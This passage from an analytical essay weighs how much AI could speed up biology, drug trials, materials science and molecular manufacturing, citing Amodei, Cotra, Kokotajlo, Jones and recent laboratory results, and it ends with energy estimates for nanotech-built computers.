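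Running more experiments in parallel helps least when each round depends on the results of the last. Suppose researchers have a million possible designs and can use each round of tests to find which tenth of the remaining designs contains the best one. They would need six rounds. With a hundred times as many tests per round, they could narrow the designs to the right thousandth each time and would need two rounds, making the search only three times faster. Better judgement could do more by ruling out most of the designs before anyone tests them, which is the kind of gain Amodei has in mind.

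Medical trials can also be shorter when treatments are better. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Amodei observes that regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about nine months, partly because they worked so well, and he thinks that taking about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast. Ageing is harder, since a trial that waits to see whether people live to 150 would take longer than his forecast period, so he hopes for reliable early signs of ageing that researchers could measure instead.

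Laws and institutions add delays that research cannot remove. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress because he thinks human failings and legal constraints are more binding. Fist, Burga and Hwang warn in *Preparing for Launch* that the American drug regulator could hold up new medicines for years and that conservation groups could block clean energy projects.

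Cotra (*Planned Obsolescence*, January 2026) doubts that such obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since it faces little regulation and already automates whatever it can. This argument is reasonable for chip design but doesn't carry over to medicine, where the slow steps involve patients and a regulator. It may not hold for machinery either. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that robots and infrastructure will be the main bottleneck once AGI exists in data centres. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also treats a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" separately. AI could invent a molecular factory years before enough of them were built to affect the economy.

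### What AI has done in laboratories

Protein design shows most clearly that computation can replace experiments. In a 2025 test, the model Chai-2 produced up to 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets, and for half of the targets at least one design attached to the target. Older methods may screen millions of candidates. Attachment is only an early step towards a drug. In January 2025, David Baker's group and colleagues reported computer-designed proteins that blocked certain snake toxins. Between 80 and 100 per cent of treated mice survived otherwise lethal doses of these toxins, though whole venom contains many others.

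Most of the time spent developing the drug rentosertib came after its design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's target, in a fatal lung disease, and the molecule. The company took about 18 months to reach a candidate and nearly four more years to get results from a mid-stage trial. The results, published in June 2025, were encouraging. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 among those on a placebo. But the trial had only 71 patients and lasted twelve weeks. Even if the first 18 months had been spent entirely on thinking, making that thinking instant would have made the whole programme only about 1.4 times faster.

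Claims about new materials have fared worse. In 2023 researchers at an automated laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of them was new. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that proposes materials with chosen properties, had a partial success in January 2025. Researchers made one of the materials it proposed, and the material's measured stiffness was within 20 per cent of the target. A chemist later argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in the model's training data.

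The most striking figure, a claimed 44 per cent increase in the number of materials discovered by scientists using AI at a large company, is unreliable. It comes from a widely discussed paper by a doctoral student at MIT. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

Robot laboratories have produced more solid gains on narrow tasks. In July 2025 a team at North Carolina State University reported a system that takes measurements continuously while chemicals flow through it, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as earlier automated methods. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The cost of making the protein fell to 40 per cent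 below the best earlier result. But the experiments covered only one protein and a well-understood process, the companies were describing their own work, and people still prepared the ingredients.

Researchers have also begun to test whether AI agents show good scientific judgement when they run experiments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees one such test, SciResearch-Eval, as a sign that the strongest models are getting better at coping with changes in their surroundings.

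These results make a large acceleration of biology more believable than it was when Amodei wrote, at least for steps that a robot can repeat quickly and measure well. They are much weaker evidence about molecular manufacturing. Protein models learned from a large body of measurements, and nobody has collected a comparable one for reactions that a machine carries out by pressing molecules together. Amodei lists data among the things that intelligence cannot replace, and gives the example of particle physics, where clever people have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

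### What if the design is wrong?

Richard Jones argues in *The slow road to digital matter* that advanced AI might plausibly make up the lost time if politics had held back molecular manufacturing. But he suspects that the programme drew the wrong lessons from living cells, in which case it is "not clear that AI will help", since even an advanced AI could not make a machine work if physics ruled it out.

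This is a good objection to assuming that AI will deliver Drexler's factory, but a weaker one to assuming that it will deliver something equally powerful. An AI that understood the physics well might abandon gears and conveyors early and save decades of wasted work. Softer machines would still meet Snodin's definition of advanced nanotechnology.

Engineered biology might serve instead of Drexler's atomically precise factories. One reader imagined merging swarms of fly-like creatures into large living robots, and thought these were more likely to work. The creatures would not need to think, because AI on ordinary computers could steer them by radio, perhaps through antennae that receive microwaves. The reader was describing only what engineering allows, and thought the real outcome might still be Drexler's factories, or something too confusing for people to follow.

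A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, so a billion of them weigh a tonne. Given enough food, a population that started with one pair and doubled every two days could reach a billion in about two months.

Davidson replied that a swarm of flies is not a useful robot. Flies cannot do the varied work of a human labourer, and it is unclear whether they could learn to take instructions. The proposal relies on metamorphosis to merge them into something larger, but in nature metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal rather than joining millions. Waste heat would be another problem. Among animals, energy use rises only with about the three-quarter power of body weight. By that rule, a billion separate flies give off nearly 180 times as much heat as one animal of the same total weight. Larger and more sophisticated animals also take longer to reproduce, so anything that can build a mine may not be able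 to multiply as fast as flies do.

Radio control answers part of the objection about instructions but none of the rest. The first superhuman AI might also not be clever enough to design either kind of machine on the chips available to it, and the many extra chips it would then need could take years to make. Engineered organisms are still a useful reply to Jones, because they start from machinery that already works in warm water. Synthetic biology and molecular manufacturing would become the same route if, as Cotra imagines, AI eventually ran inside microscopic machines, much like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

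### If molecular manufacturing comes first

Kokotajlo thought molecular manufacturing unlikely to arrive before AGI. If it did, he expected someone to use it to build AGI before the world economy grew by 9 per cent in a single year. He started from a suggestion that a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube could perform 10^21 calculations a second. A data centre might then perform 10^26 a second, or about 10^32 in ten days, which is roughly five million times the computing used to train GPT-4. He thought this much computing would let developers reach AGI by brute force.

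Snodin also finds it very plausible that nanotechnology would make transformative AI arrive sooner. He guesses this effect would come before the new weapons he worries about. Computers are a natural first product of the technology because a few grams could be worth a lot.

The argument depends on computers becoming far more efficient, as well as smaller. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, uses about 700 watts for 10^15 calculations a second. At that efficiency, 10^26 calculations a second would take 70 terawatts, nearly four times the rate at which the world uses energy. The physical minimum is far lower. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so if each calculation erased 100 bits, the data centre could in theory run on about 29 megawatts. A real machine that needed a thousand times the minimum would take 29 gigawatts, the output of 29 large nuclear reactors.

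Adding computing power might also fail to produce AGI if AGI depends more on better data or a new method. But cheap computing would let researchers try many more methods and run enormous numbers of copies of whatever worked. It would help brain emulation too, although Amodei thinks copying a human mind would probably take longer than 5 to 10 years even with powerful AI.

Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest for a mature technology that can make efficient computers in bulk. An early factory that made only sensors or medical devices would do little to advance AI, and could remain a separate route for years. It would also be much less likely to transform civilisation by itself.
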